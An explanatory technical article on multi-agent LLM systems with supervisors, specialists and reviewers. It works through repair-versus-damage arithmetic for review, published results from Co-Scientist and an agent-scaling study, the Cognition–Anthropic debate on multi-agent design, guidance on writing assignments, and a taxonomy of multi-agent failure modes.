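# Multi-agent LLM systems with a supervisor, specialists and a reviewer: how shared memory and review affect correctness

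## The parts of the system and how review changes accuracy

In a multi-agent LLM system, several agents, each running on a large language model (LLM), work on parts of one job. In a common design, a supervisor splits the job and assigns the parts, specialists do the work, a reviewer checks it, and a shared memory carries results between agents. Review is meant to raise correctness, but it can also lower it, because a specialist may spoil good work while revising it after the reviewer wrongly rejects it. The net effect can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

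### The parts

A language model takes in text and produces text. It can use only what it learned in training and what is in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. The context window holds its instructions, the question, any documents, and its own output so far. A tool is a program that the model can call, such as a web search, a database query or a command line. The model writes a request, and the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the context window.

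An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with instructions, tools and some memory. The harness is the software that supplies these, along with any checks on the output. Two agents can run on the same model and differ only in their instructions, their tools and the contents of their context windows. Because each agent has its own window, a specialist can read hundreds of pages without filling the supervisor's, but the supervisor then works only from what the specialist passes back.

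The supervisor, also called an orchestrator or lead, splits the task, assigns the parts and assembles the results. A specialist handles one part, often with its own tools and instructions. A specialist's output is called a candidate until the system accepts it. The reviewer, also called an evaluator, critic or verifier, reads a candidate and returns a verdict and a critique that explains what is wrong. Shared memory is any store that several agents can read and write, such as a message pool, a database or a library of results.

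External checkers and graders also judge outputs and are easy to confuse with the reviewer. An external checker is a program, such as a test suite, a compiler or a proof assistant, whose result does not depend on a model's judgment. A grader is whatever scores the final output in an experiment. It should be separate from the reviewer, because otherwise the experiment measures how well the system produces output that its own reviewer approves.

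### One cycle of work

In outline, one full cycle looks like this:

```
tasks = supervisor.split(job)
for task in tasks:
    specialist = supervisor.assign(task)
    candidate = specialist.produce(task, memory.read(task))
    memory.write(task, candidate, "awaiting review")
    verdict, critique = reviewer.check(task, candidate)
    while verdict == "reject" and rounds_left(task):
        candidate = specialist.revise(task, candidate, critique)
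        memory.write(task, candidate, "awaiting review")
        verdict, critique = reviewer.check(task, candidate)
    memory.write(task, candidate, verdict)
result = supervisor.assemble(job, memory.read_all())
```

Suppose the job is to compare the debts of three companies using their annual reports. The supervisor creates one task per company. A specialist finds a figure and writes it to memory, and the reviewer compares it with the report. If the figure is from the wrong year, the reviewer rejects it and points out the mistake, and the specialist tries again. Once the reviewer has accepted all three figures, the supervisor reads them from memory and writes the comparison.

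Even this small program can go wrong in several ways. If the supervisor asked for total debt in one task and long-term debt in another, a reviewer that sees one task at a time cannot detect the mismatch. If the reviewer accepts a wrong figure, every agent that later reads it from the memory will see it as checked work. If the rounds run out before the reviewer accepts a candidate, the memory holds a rejected one, so the harness needs a rule for what the supervisor may do with it.

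### Co-Scientist, a working example

Google's Co-Scientist, which proposes research hypotheses to scientists, has all four parts but arranges them differently from the loop above. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025; current text published in *Nature*, May 2026) describes a version in which every agent runs on Gemini 2.0. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language. The Supervisor turns this goal into a queue of tasks and assigns worker processes to six kinds of specialised agent, which run in parallel without waiting for one another.

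The Generation agent searches the literature and writes the first hypotheses, partly by simulating debates among experts. The Reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer, first discarding obvious failures in a quick review without web search, then checking the remaining hypotheses against published work. In its most thorough review, it breaks a hypothesis into assumptions and tests each separately. The Ranking agent runs a tournament that compares hypotheses in pairs. Each new hypothesis starts with a rating of 1,200 under Elo, the chess rating system, and gains or loses points with each match. The agent compares the highest-ranked pairs through a simulated debate of several turns and gives weaker pairs a single comparison.

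The Evolution agent combines, simplifies or extends the top-ranked hypotheses in the tournament. The Proximity agent measures how similar hypotheses are, which helps remove duplicates and pair related ideas in matches. The Meta-review agent summarises faults that recur across all reviews and debates, and the harness appends this feedback to the other agents' instructions for the next round. At the end, the Meta-review agent also writes the overview that the scientist reads. According to Google DeepMind's public description, *Co-Scientist* (2026), most of the system's computation goes to verification.

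The Supervisor periodically writes statistics to what the paper calls the context memory. They cover how many hypotheses exist, how many await review, how far the tournament has progressed, and which methods of producing hypotheses are working, for instance whether new ideas from Generation do better than reworked ones from Evolution. The Supervisor uses these statistics to decide which agents to run next and when to stop. The memory also stores the state of the agents so the system can restart after a failure.

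The Evolution agent never overwrites a hypothesis. It adds the revision as a new hypothesis, which has to win its own matches, and the original stays in the pool. This matters a good deal for correctness, because a bad revision does harm only if the Ranking agent ranks it above the better original. In the simple loop above, by contrast, a revision replaces the original as soon as the specialist writes it.

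Gottweis and colleagues measured output quality in several ways, some of which provide stronger evidence than others. Across 203 research goals, Elo ratings rose steadily as the system used more computation. But the ratings come from the system's own Ranking agent, so the reviewer is also the grader. The team checked the ratings against known answers using GPQA diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Answers with higher ratings were correct more often, and the top-rated answer was correct on 78.4% of questions.

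Experts also compared outputs blind on 11 research goals, a very small sample. They ranked Co-Scientist ahead of Gemini 2.0 models and OpenAI's o1, with the best average rank of the four systems (2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst). They scored it 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. In the Elo comparison, OpenAI's o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1 were competitive with much less computation, so the budgets were not matched. In a matched-budget comparison, each system may use the same number of tokens or cost the same amount of money.

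Oncologists picked five existing drugs from Co-Scientist's suggestions for acute myeloid leukaemia, and three of them reduced the viability of leukaemia cells in culture. This result reflects the experts' choices as well as the system's suggestions. Google DeepMind has since extended Co-Scientist to plan experiments, run laboratory equipment and write papers, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA co-chercheuse de Google DeepMind planifie désormais des expériences* (2026).

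The tests of single agents are more useful for judging the effect of review itself. On GPQA, the Reflection agent scored a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 64.3% of the time without web search and 65.1% with it. Guessing would give 50%, so the agent is a weak filter for wrong answers. Revision did somewhat better. On the 134 of 150 questions where a reworked hypothesis had finished top of the tournament, the best original hypothesis was right 70.9% of the time and the best reworked one 75.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 11, so revision may have had no effect.

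A gain of 4.5 percentage points on 134 questions is six more right answers. Revision might have corrected six wrong answers without changing any right ones to wrong, or corrected twenty and made fourteen right ones wrong. A builder would improve the system differently in each case.

### The accounting

Separating the fixes from the breakages takes three quantities. Let A be accuracy before review, the share of candidates that are right. Let R be the chance that a wrong candidate ends up right after review and revision, and D the chance that a right candidate ends up wrong. Then

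accuracy after review = A + (1 − A)R − A·D

The middle term counts repairs, which can happen only among the wrong candidates, and the last term counts damage, which can happen only among the right ones. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that this is an exact identity with no modelling assumption, provided that the tasks and the pass-or-fail rule are the same before and after the step. It applies to steps that change answers. If the reviewer only issues verdicts and nobody revises, there is no R or D to measure, and the reviewer is a classifier with one error rate for right candidates and another for wrong ones.

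The table shows how review changes accuracy at four starting levels in an invented system with R = 0.25 and D = 0.03. The review step fixes a quarter of the wrong candidates and makes 3% of the right ones wrong. The last column gives the damage rate at which review would stop improving accuracy if R stayed at 0.25.

| Accuracy before review (A) | Gained by repair | Lost to damage | Net change | Break-even D |
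|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5 points | 1.5 points | +11.0 points | 25% |
| 75% | 6.25 points | 2.25 points | +4.0 points | 8.3% |
| 90% | 2.5 points | 2.7 points | −0.2 points | 2.8% |
| 95% | 1.25 points | 2.85 points | −1.6 points | 1.3% |

The reviewer and the reviser are equally good in every row, but the mix of right and wrong candidates changes. At 90% accuracy, there are nine right candidates that could be spoiled for every wrong one that could be fixed. Review raises accuracy only when the share of candidates it fixes, (1 − A)R, is greater than the share it spoils, A·D. This happens when A is below R / (R + D), which for the invented system is 0.25 / 0.28, or about 89%.

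A strong system therefore needs a reviewer that rarely damages correct answers. At 95% accuracy, R must be more than 19 times D for review to help. Reitich notes that even a reviewer that repaired every wrong answer would lower accuracy if it damaged more than one in nineteen correct ones. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes the same base-rate effect and presents it as especially relevant to reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly. Upgrading the specialists without changing the review step can thus make a useful reviewer harmful.

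Review can lower accuracy in self-correction, where one model acts as both specialist and reviewer. *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials science questions, tested self-correction on five models that do not reason at length before answering. Revision made 342 answers worse and 233 better. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions, 1.8% on medium ones and 1.1% on hard ones, which is consistent with revision doing more harm where more answers were right to begin with. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the cause was a critique that reported an error that did not exist.

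Published averages often don't show how many wrong answers review corrects and how many right answers it spoils. In a 2024 experiment by Huang and colleagues that Reitich reanalysed, GPT-4 got 191 of 200 school mathematics problems right at first and 183 right after one round of self-correction. The model could have corrected none of its nine wrong answers and spoiled eight right ones, or corrected all nine and spoiled seventeen.

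### What R and D consist of

R is a product of three steps, and each can fail separately:

R = recall × uptake × success of the revision

Recall is the share of wrong candidates that the reviewer rejects. Uptake is the share of those rejections that lead the specialist to change its next candidate, since a specialist may receive a valid objection and still return the same answer. Success is the share of those changed candidates that are correct. In the invented system, R = 0.25 could come from 62.5% recall, 80% uptake and 50% success. Perfect recall would raise R only to 0.40, because the other two steps would still fail in 60% of cases.

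D has the same structure. It starts with the false-rejection rate, the share of right candidates that the reviewer rejects. If the reviewer rejects 5% of them, the specialist changes 80% of those, and three quarters of the changed ones end up wrong, D is 0.03. When a question has a single right answer, any change to that answer makes it wrong, but a program or a report can change in many ways and still be correct.

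*The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) uses nearly the same breakdown but combines uptake and success into one repair rate. Keeping them separate is useful because their remedies differ. In *MatSciBench*, 56.1% of the wrong answers that stayed wrong were simply repeated, which gives an idea of how much uptake can matter.

An experiment can also remove the reviewer's errors by telling the model truthfully whether its answer is wrong. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) did this with five models on four-option questions. Accuracy was between 1.1 points (DeepSeek-R1) and 7.4 points (GPT-4o) higher than with ordinary self-reflection. However, a model that rules out its wrong first choice and guesses among the other three will be right a third of the time, so correcting about 33% of wrong answers on this kind of test doesn't show that the model understood its mistakes.

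Scoring can also make review look more effective than it is. Most experiments use a program that extracts the final answer and marks the response wrong if it finds none. If a first draft runs out of space before it states an answer and the revision states one, the program counts a repair, although the reasoning may not have changed. Chen and colleagues separated such format effects from real changes of answer in Qwen3.5 models of up to 9 billion parameters, in Gemma-4-12B and in two far larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. Format effects outweighed real ones where unreadable answers were reasonably common. In the smaller set of tests on the two large models, revision appeared to add as much as 27.5 points, but none of the net change came from cases where the program could read both answers. Including format effects in R therefore makes the reviewer look better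 than it is.

### The rates belong to the whole arrangement

R and D depend on which model receives which other model's work, so they can't be looked up once for a model and reused. Reitich shows this in a test on 500 arithmetic problems, where a model solved each problem alone and then again after seeing another model's worked solution. This isn't strictly review, but R and D can be calculated the same way. When Llama 3.2 saw Mistral's solutions, it corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral saw Llama's solutions, it corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and lost only 10 of its 173 right ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

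The reviser's input can matter as much as the choice of reviser. Reitich also asked a model to revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the input also included a helper artifact written by another model, it broke 100, although the task, the reviser and its core instruction were unchanged. Shared memory also passes one agent's output to another, so extra material in memory can raise D even if the reviewer and the specialist stay the same. Anyone using the formula for prediction should measure R and D again after changing the models, the instructions, the mix of tasks or the contents of memory.

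Repeating the review does not remove the limit either. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that, for a single question, the probability of a right answer approaches R / (R + D), the break-even accuracy from before, if the model sees only its latest answer and the two rates stay constant. The invented system's accuracy would rise from 50% to 61%, then to about 69%, and level off near 89%. If it started at 95%, it would fall towards 89%. A real workload mixes questions with different rates, so the pooled figure is only a rough guide to where accuracy will settle.

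A system can do better by leaving most good drafts unedited. In *When Self-Verification Hurts*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) used the break-even condition to decide when to edit answers about financial reports, testing Qwen3 and Mistral models. They scored each answer by the separate facts it had to get right. The system estimates what share of those facts a draft has missed and edits the draft only if that share exceeds D / (R + D), where R is the rate at which editing recovers missed facts and D is the rate at which it damages correct ones. Both rates were measured beforehand on practice questions. An ordinary check-and-revise pass recovered 8.1% of the missed facts and damaged 6.7% of the correct ones. At those average rates, editing recovers more facts than it damages only in drafts that miss more than about 45% of the required facts. The gated system, which also told the model where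 to look and restricted what it could change, recovered 14.6% and damaged 2.1%, using 56% more tokens than the ordinary pass.

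## Deciding whether to use several agents

The same accounting applies to the choice between one agent and a team. A team will solve some tasks that one agent fails and fail some that one agent would have solved, and it usually costs more. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison. Its 2026 revision covers 260 configurations, each combining one model, one benchmark and one way of arranging the agents. The main models are GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. All are now more than a year old, so current models will probably score higher, and the gap between one agent and a team may differ.

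### One agent and four kinds of team

Kim and colleagues compared five architectures:

- Single: one agent does the whole task in one loop, with at most 10 iterations.
- Independent: three agents work in parallel without communicating, and the harness joins their outputs end to end without comparing them or taking a vote.
- Centralized: a supervisor directs three specialists over as many as five rounds and combines what they return.
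- Decentralized: three agents with no supervisor debate for three rounds and try to agree on an answer.
- Hybrid: a supervisor directs the specialists, who can also send some messages to each other.

The centralized architecture is closest to the supervisor-and-specialists design, but it has no separate reviewer. The supervisor cross-checks the specialists' work while combining it.

The table shows one agent's average success rate on each benchmark and the relative change with three of the team architectures. On Finance-Agent, for instance, success rose from 34.9% to 63.1% with a centralized team, a gain of 28 percentage points and a relative change of 80.8%.

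| Benchmark | Task | One agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across websites | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software bugs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
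| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% | −6.5% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Of the team architectures, hybrid teams had the smallest losses on PlanCraft (−39.1%) and SWE-bench Verified (−2.1%), but they took about six times as many turns as one agent. Across all benchmarks and team architectures, the average change was −0.3%, but the standard deviation was 37.5%, so the average doesn't predict the result on any particular task.

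Records of individual runs suggest why the two extremes differ. To craft a diorite wall in PlanCraft, one agent looks up the recipe, moves the blocks into place and crafts the item, in three turns. A centralized team assigned the recipe lookup to one specialist, the inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. Using separate specialists for the first two jobs was pointless, because looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent can already see the inventory. On Finance-Agent, one agent worked through its sources in sequence and covered too few of them. A team could assign regulatory news, company filings and operations to different specialists, who didn't need each other's results to begin.

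On PlanCraft, the centralized teams had an average success rate of 28.2%, so they must have failed at least half of the tasks that one agent solved, and more than half if they also solved some that it failed.

Figures from Kim and colleagues suggest that centralized teams used more compute than single agents, although the researchers describe the budgets as matched. A team could run three specialists for three iterations in each of five rounds, or 45 iterations plus the supervisor's work, while a single agent could run 10. In practice, teams averaged 27.7 turns and single agents 7.2. Single agents and teams succeeded on almost the same share of tasks (46.6% and 46.3%), but single agents had about three times as many successes per token, so the teams must have used about three times as many tokens. The extra tokens may explain some of the teams' gain on Finance-Agent, but the teams did worse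 than single agents on PlanCraft despite using more.

### The 45% threshold

According to Kim and colleagues, more agents bring negative returns once one agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The figure comes from a regression, a statistical model that predicts each configuration's success rate from the capability of the language model, the number of tools, the single agent's score and other properties. Roughly, the fitted effect of adding agents is

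0.040 − 0.236 × s

where s is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect reaches zero at s = 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%.

This threshold is much less certain than it looks. The 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the crossing point could be well above or below the estimate. The second number has a p-value of 0.004 in the basic analysis, but that rises to 0.105 when the analysis allows for results on the same benchmark being related, and to 0.084 after a separate correction for testing 19 coefficients. Kim and colleagues call this saturation their most robust finding, but the coefficient that passes both checks is the positive one for the single agent's score on its own, which means only that systems of all kinds do better on tasks that one agent does well.

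The scores on the two coding benchmarks offer some direct support. They cover nine models, with Gemini 3 Flash in place of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had retired. In all nine cases where a single agent scored below 45%, at least one of the four teams beat it. In the nine cases where the single agent scored 45% or higher, a team beat it in only one. That was GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, where a decentralized team scored 70% and the single agent scored 65%.

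But each score is based on only 20 tasks and could be off by about 20 points, and this comparison is between one agent's score and the best of four team scores. An agent that scored low partly through bad luck will tend to lose that comparison even if teams have no real advantage. A low single-agent score also doesn't mean that every kind of team will do better. On Terminal-Bench, a single agent scored below 45% with six models, but a centralized team beat it with only two of them. Workbench is an exception in the other direction, since decentralized teams improved results there despite a starting score of 62.9%.

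Some ceiling is plausible, for the same reason that review stops helping an accurate system. But the break-even level depends on the team's repair and damage rates, which differ between tasks, so 45% is better treated as a reason to test than as a rule.

### What error amplification measures

Kim and colleagues report error amplification of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralized ones, which looks like evidence for review. In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Google's public account of the earlier version, Kim and Liu (2026) describe error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. They credit the supervisor with catching errors before they spread. If that were right, a supervisor's checks would stop about three quarters of the errors that get through in an independent team.

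The revised paper defines the figures differently, and it has two measures. The task-level measure compares failure rates:

task-level amplification = share of tasks the team fails / share of tasks one agent fails

A value above 1 means the team fails more often than one agent. Across all benchmarks, one agent failed 53.4% of tasks, independent teams 63.0% and centralized teams 53.7%. These averages give 1.18 for independent teams and 1.01 for centralized ones, while Kim and colleagues quote a range of about 1.1 to 1.3. On Finance-Agent, the centralized team failed far fewer tasks than one agent, giving a value of 0.57.

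The larger figures come from the trace-level measure, which uses the tokens in the agents' run records to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. Independent teams therefore didn't make 17 times as many errors. Kim and colleagues describe the estimate but give no formula. It is especially hard to interpret for independent teams, whose agents exchange no messages and, by the paper's count, have no coordination failures. These teams also took only 58% more turns than a single agent.

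Even a clear measure of errors would not isolate the effect of review here. Unlike an independent team, a centralized one has a supervisor that splits the task, sends specialists back for further rounds, sees all their results and writes a single answer. The centralized team also takes more than twice as many turns. Any of these differences could raise accuracy even if the supervisor never rejected a wrong result. In the paper's breakdown of errors, the widest gap was in answers that left out facts established earlier, at 8.3% for centralized teams and 24.1% for independent ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this gap to the supervisor's synthesis of the results, which is separate from checking them.

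Fortune (2025) reported that teams of independent agents did 57% better than a single agent on Finance-Agent, which implies a score of about 55%. Centralized teams, which have a supervisor, scored 63.1%. About 20 of the 28 points gained over a single agent therefore came without a supervisor, and the other 8 reflect everything a supervisor adds, including its checks. To measure the effect of review alone, an experiment would have to remove only the checking and keep the same supervisor, specialists and budget.

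The regression doesn't settle the question either. Trace-level amplification had no significant effect on success (p = 0.658), and neither did its interaction with the number of tools, but its interaction with the single agent's score was significant. The regression also assigns one fixed value of amplification to each architecture. With only five values, it can't reliably separate the effect of amplification from that of other differences between the architectures.

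### What the predictive model can predict

Kim and colleagues also used the regression to choose architectures. Its cross-validated R² is 0.373, so it accounts for about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations left out of the fit. Yet it picked the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice.

The two results are compatible because choosing an architecture requires only ranking the options correctly. In a hypothetical task, the five architectures might succeed 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 50% of the time, while a model predicts 50%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 70%. Every prediction is 20 points too high, which lowers R², but the best architecture still has the highest prediction. Kim and colleagues' regression could likewise be wrong about how hard a benchmark is and still rank the architectures on it correctly.

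The 87% was also measured on held-out configurations from the same six benchmarks used to fit the regression, so a builder with a new kind of task can't assume the same success. Kim and colleagues tried the regression on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, using BrowseComp-Plus. It recommended a hybrid team each time and predicted 56% success. The hybrid teams scored between 39% and 44%, and a centralized or decentralized team did better with all three models. Most of the regression's explanatory power comes from the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, which alone give an R² of 0.360. The other 16 parameters add only 0.013.

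According to Kim and Liu, the earlier version of the study covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks and had an R² of 0.513. The revision added SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and its regression explained less of the variation. The interaction between coordination overhead and the number of tools was highly significant on the original four benchmarks but not significant on all six. The headline gain on Finance-Agent changed only from 80.9% to 80.8%, and the 87% figure stayed the same. Citations of the study should therefore specify the version.

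### The dispute between Cognition and Anthropic

Two companies that build agents took apparently opposite positions in June 2025. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published a post by its co-founder Walden Yan called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". According to *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the post, Yan's first principle is that agents should share the full record of their work, because a specialist that receives only a short message can misread its task. His other principle is that actions contain hidden decisions. An agent writing code also makes style and design choices that nobody asked about, and agents working in parallel may choose differently.

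In jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Yan gave the example of two agents building a clone of the game Flappy Bird, one making the background and the other the bird. The background comes out looking like a Mario game, and the bird seems to belong to a different game. Giving both agents the full context helps, but neither can see what the other is deciding at that moment. Yan preferred to have agents work in sequence, each seeing everything before it, with a model that compresses the history when it grows too long. Yan made an exception for helpers that only read, for instance to find files or imports and report back. Even these can return contradictory findings, which the main agent must resolve without having seen the evidence.

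Anthropic published its account of Claude's research feature at almost the same time, and Willison (2025) quotes it at length in *Anthropic*. A lead agent plans the research, and several subagents search in parallel, each with its own context window. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal evaluation. When asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the multi-agent system found the answers but the single agent didn't.

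The multi-agent system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Single agents used about 4 times as many as a chat, so the team used nearly four times as many as one agent, if the averages describe similar work. The 90.2% gain therefore does not show how much better a team would do than a single agent given the same number of tokens. Anthropic reported that token use alone explained about 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. A single agent with more tokens might have closed part of the gap, although it would still have had only one context window.

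Cognition and Anthropic disagreed less than their titles suggest, since Cognition was mostly describing agents that write code together and Anthropic agents that read separately. In the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool*, Anthropic warned that teams were a poor fit for work in which agents must share context or depend on one another, such as most coding. Kellogg (2025), in *The Case Against Multi-Agents*, also saw no real conflict, noting that Cognition's system was already a multi-agent one because it used a separate model to compress context.

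Cognition (2026) announced in April 2026 that conditions had changed and that Devin now used several agents in a few specific ways. According to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), Yan's new rule is that one agent should write while others advise, and a separate reviewer now checks Devin's code. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs per pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and 58% of them are severe. These figures show that the reviewer catches serious bugs, but they don't measure how many bugs it misses or how often it objects to correct code.

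Cognition also runs a manager agent that splits larger projects among child agents, so it no longer limits helpers to reading. It still regards loose networks of negotiating agents as mostly a distraction. Better models may explain part of the change. In *The Age of Async Agents*, a Latent Space interview with Yan and the developer Cole Murray, Murray dates the shift to December 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 could turn a good specification into a finished pull request with little help.

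Anthropic has since published its own guide. According to gu-log's summary, a team is worth using in three situations: when irrelevant material would clutter one agent's context, when parts of the work can run in parallel, and when some parts need specialised agents. Both companies now recommend teams for some jobs and advise against them as a default.

Kim and colleagues' results only partly fit this agreement. Teams did slightly worse than one agent on SWE-bench Verified, as you would expect from Yan's original argument. But on BrowseComp-Plus, the benchmark most like Anthropic's research feature, centralized teams gained only 0.2% on average, so a builder can't count on a large gain even for read-only jobs.

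### Making the choice

A builder can start by listing the proposed parts of the task and checking whether a specialist could finish each one without knowing what the others will decide. Work on three companies' annual reports can be split this way, but work on three files of one program often can't, because a choice made in one file constrains the next. If only the reading can be split, parallel agents can do the reading and one agent can write the result. If nothing can be split, a single agent should do the work, and a reviewer may be worth adding because review doesn't require splitting the task.

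The next step is to measure how well one agent does on a sample of real tasks, using a current model and the full set of tools, and to examine its failures. A team might fix failures caused by running out of context or covering too few sources, but a wrong early assumption may spread to every specialist. If the single agent's success rate is above about 45%, a builder should want evidence from their own tasks before adding agents. Below that, a team is worth testing, though it may still do worse, as results on Terminal-Bench show.

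The number of tools is a weaker guide. Kim and colleagues conclude that coordination overhead hurts tool-heavy tasks more, but their six benchmarks have only six different tool counts, and the effect is not significant once the analysis groups results by benchmark (p = 0.205). The sign of the coefficient also fits their explanation poorly, because it implies that efficient architectures, of which the single agent is the most efficient, do relatively worse as tools are added. Kim and colleagues themselves recommend a decentralized team for tasks like Workbench, which has 16 tools, and Anthropic lists work with many complex tools among the strengths of teams. A better test is whether a single agent often picks the wrong tool. If it does, specialists with fewer tools each may help.

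Finally, the choice depends on what an error costs. Suppose one agent costs $0.50 per task and gets 80% right, while a team costs $2.00 and gets 86% right. Over 100 tasks, the team costs $150 more and makes six fewer errors, or $25 per error avoided. That may be a good price for preventing a faulty payment, but it is expensive if a person can correct the error in a minute. The builder should also test what one agent, with or without a reviewer, could achieve for $2.00 per task.

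The computation a team needs can rise quickly as agents are added. In Kim and colleagues' data, the number of turns rises roughly with the number of agents to the power 1.7, so doubling the team more than triples the turns. The choice of framework also matters. Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, ran the same trip-planning task with GPT-4o mini in two popular frameworks. LangGraph used 4 model calls and 138 input tokens, while CrewAI used 7 calls and 2,677 tokens. In a separate test, requiring plans in a fixed format cut accuracy by as much as 32 points because models broke the format, not because they reasoned badly. If a team does badly in a trial, it is worth checking for problems like these before abandoning the design.

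## Dividing the work and setting acceptance criteria

The supervisor must divide the job into assignments. A specialist often receives little information beyond its own assignment, and the reviewer needs a standard to check the output against. A vague assignment can therefore cause an error and also prevent the reviewer from recognising it.

### What an assignment must contain

A usable assignment has six parts:

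- the goal, including what the result is for
- the inputs, meaning the documents, data and earlier decisions that the specialist must use
- the limits on sources, spending and actions, and when to ask instead of guessing
- the output format
- the test of completion, in terms that a program or a reviewer can check
- who answers for the check, both on this part and on the assembled result

In the invented job of comparing three companies' debts, a weak assignment for one company might be "Find Northfield's debt in its annual report." Suppose the report lists $120 million of short-term borrowings, $840 million of long-term borrowings and $150 million of lease liabilities. The specialist could defensibly return $840 million, $960 million or $1,110 million, depending on which items it counts as debt. The reviewer would have no grounds for rejecting any of these figures, even if the other specialists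 counted different items.

An adequate assignment for the same invented subtask could look like this:

| Part | Assignment |
|---|---|
| Goal | Report Northfield's total borrowings on 31 December 2025. The supervisor will compare the figure with those of two other companies. |
| Inputs | The balance sheet and notes in Northfield's 2025 annual report. Total borrowings means short-term plus long-term borrowings, without lease liabilities. |
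| Limits | Use no other source and do not estimate. Stop after 20 tool calls. If the report does not separate leases from borrowings, return a question instead of a figure. |
| Output format | Both components and the total, in millions of US dollars, with a page number for each component. |
| Test of completion | Both components appear on the cited pages under the right date, and they add up to the total. |
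| Who answers for the check | A script checks the sum. The reviewer opens the cited pages. The supervisor answers for using the same definition and date for all three companies. |

Only $960 million now passes. But there is a new risk: if the supervisor defined borrowings badly, all three specialists would use that definition and their figures would still pass. The shared definitions are therefore worth checking before any specialist starts.

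The output format should be no stricter than the next step requires. *MASLab* (2025), a shared codebase for comparing multi-agent methods, includes an error analysis of AgentVerse, a framework that recruits a team of agents for each task. With Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small model, format errors caused 53% of AgentVerse's failures on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and 57% on MATH, a set of competition problems. In these cases the system never produced a final answer. A harness can catch such errors with a simple program and ask the agent to resubmit, which takes less compute than sending the output to a reviewer.

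Real assignments can be much longer. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) reproduces the instructions given to Codex Multiagent-v2, an OpenAI system in which a root agent delegates research to other agents. For each line of research, the root agent had to record an owner, a hypothesis, a test, the expected outputs and the remaining gap. It could stop only after meeting a list of conditions, including that its conclusions had passed an audit by agents looking for faults.

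Even so, the system recovered only 15.4% of the findings in three published papers that the researchers had withheld from it. The researchers' own system, Station, recovered 62.7%. The two systems differ in their models and in much else, so the gap isn't evidence against detailed assignments, but the low score shows that a thorough template doesn't guarantee a good result.

### How multi-agent systems fail

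Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) produced a widely used list of failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They collected traces, the full records of runs, from seven systems: MetaGPT, ChatDev, HyperAgent, AppWorld, AG2, Magentic-One and OpenManus. The tasks included programming, mathematics and general assistant work. The models came from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families, which are now old.

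To develop the taxonomy, six expert annotators started with 150 traces and no fixed list of failures, and grouped the problems they found. Annotators then labelled small batches independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's o1 then applied the definitions to more than 1,600 traces. Its agreement with the human labels was lower, at 0.77, and the published shares depend mostly on its labels.

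| Category | Failure mode | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Breaking the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Acting outside the assigned role | 1.5% |
| | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| Coordination between agents (32.35%) | Restarting a conversation without reason | 2.2% |
| | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
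| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Stopping too early | 6.2% |
| | Checking incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |

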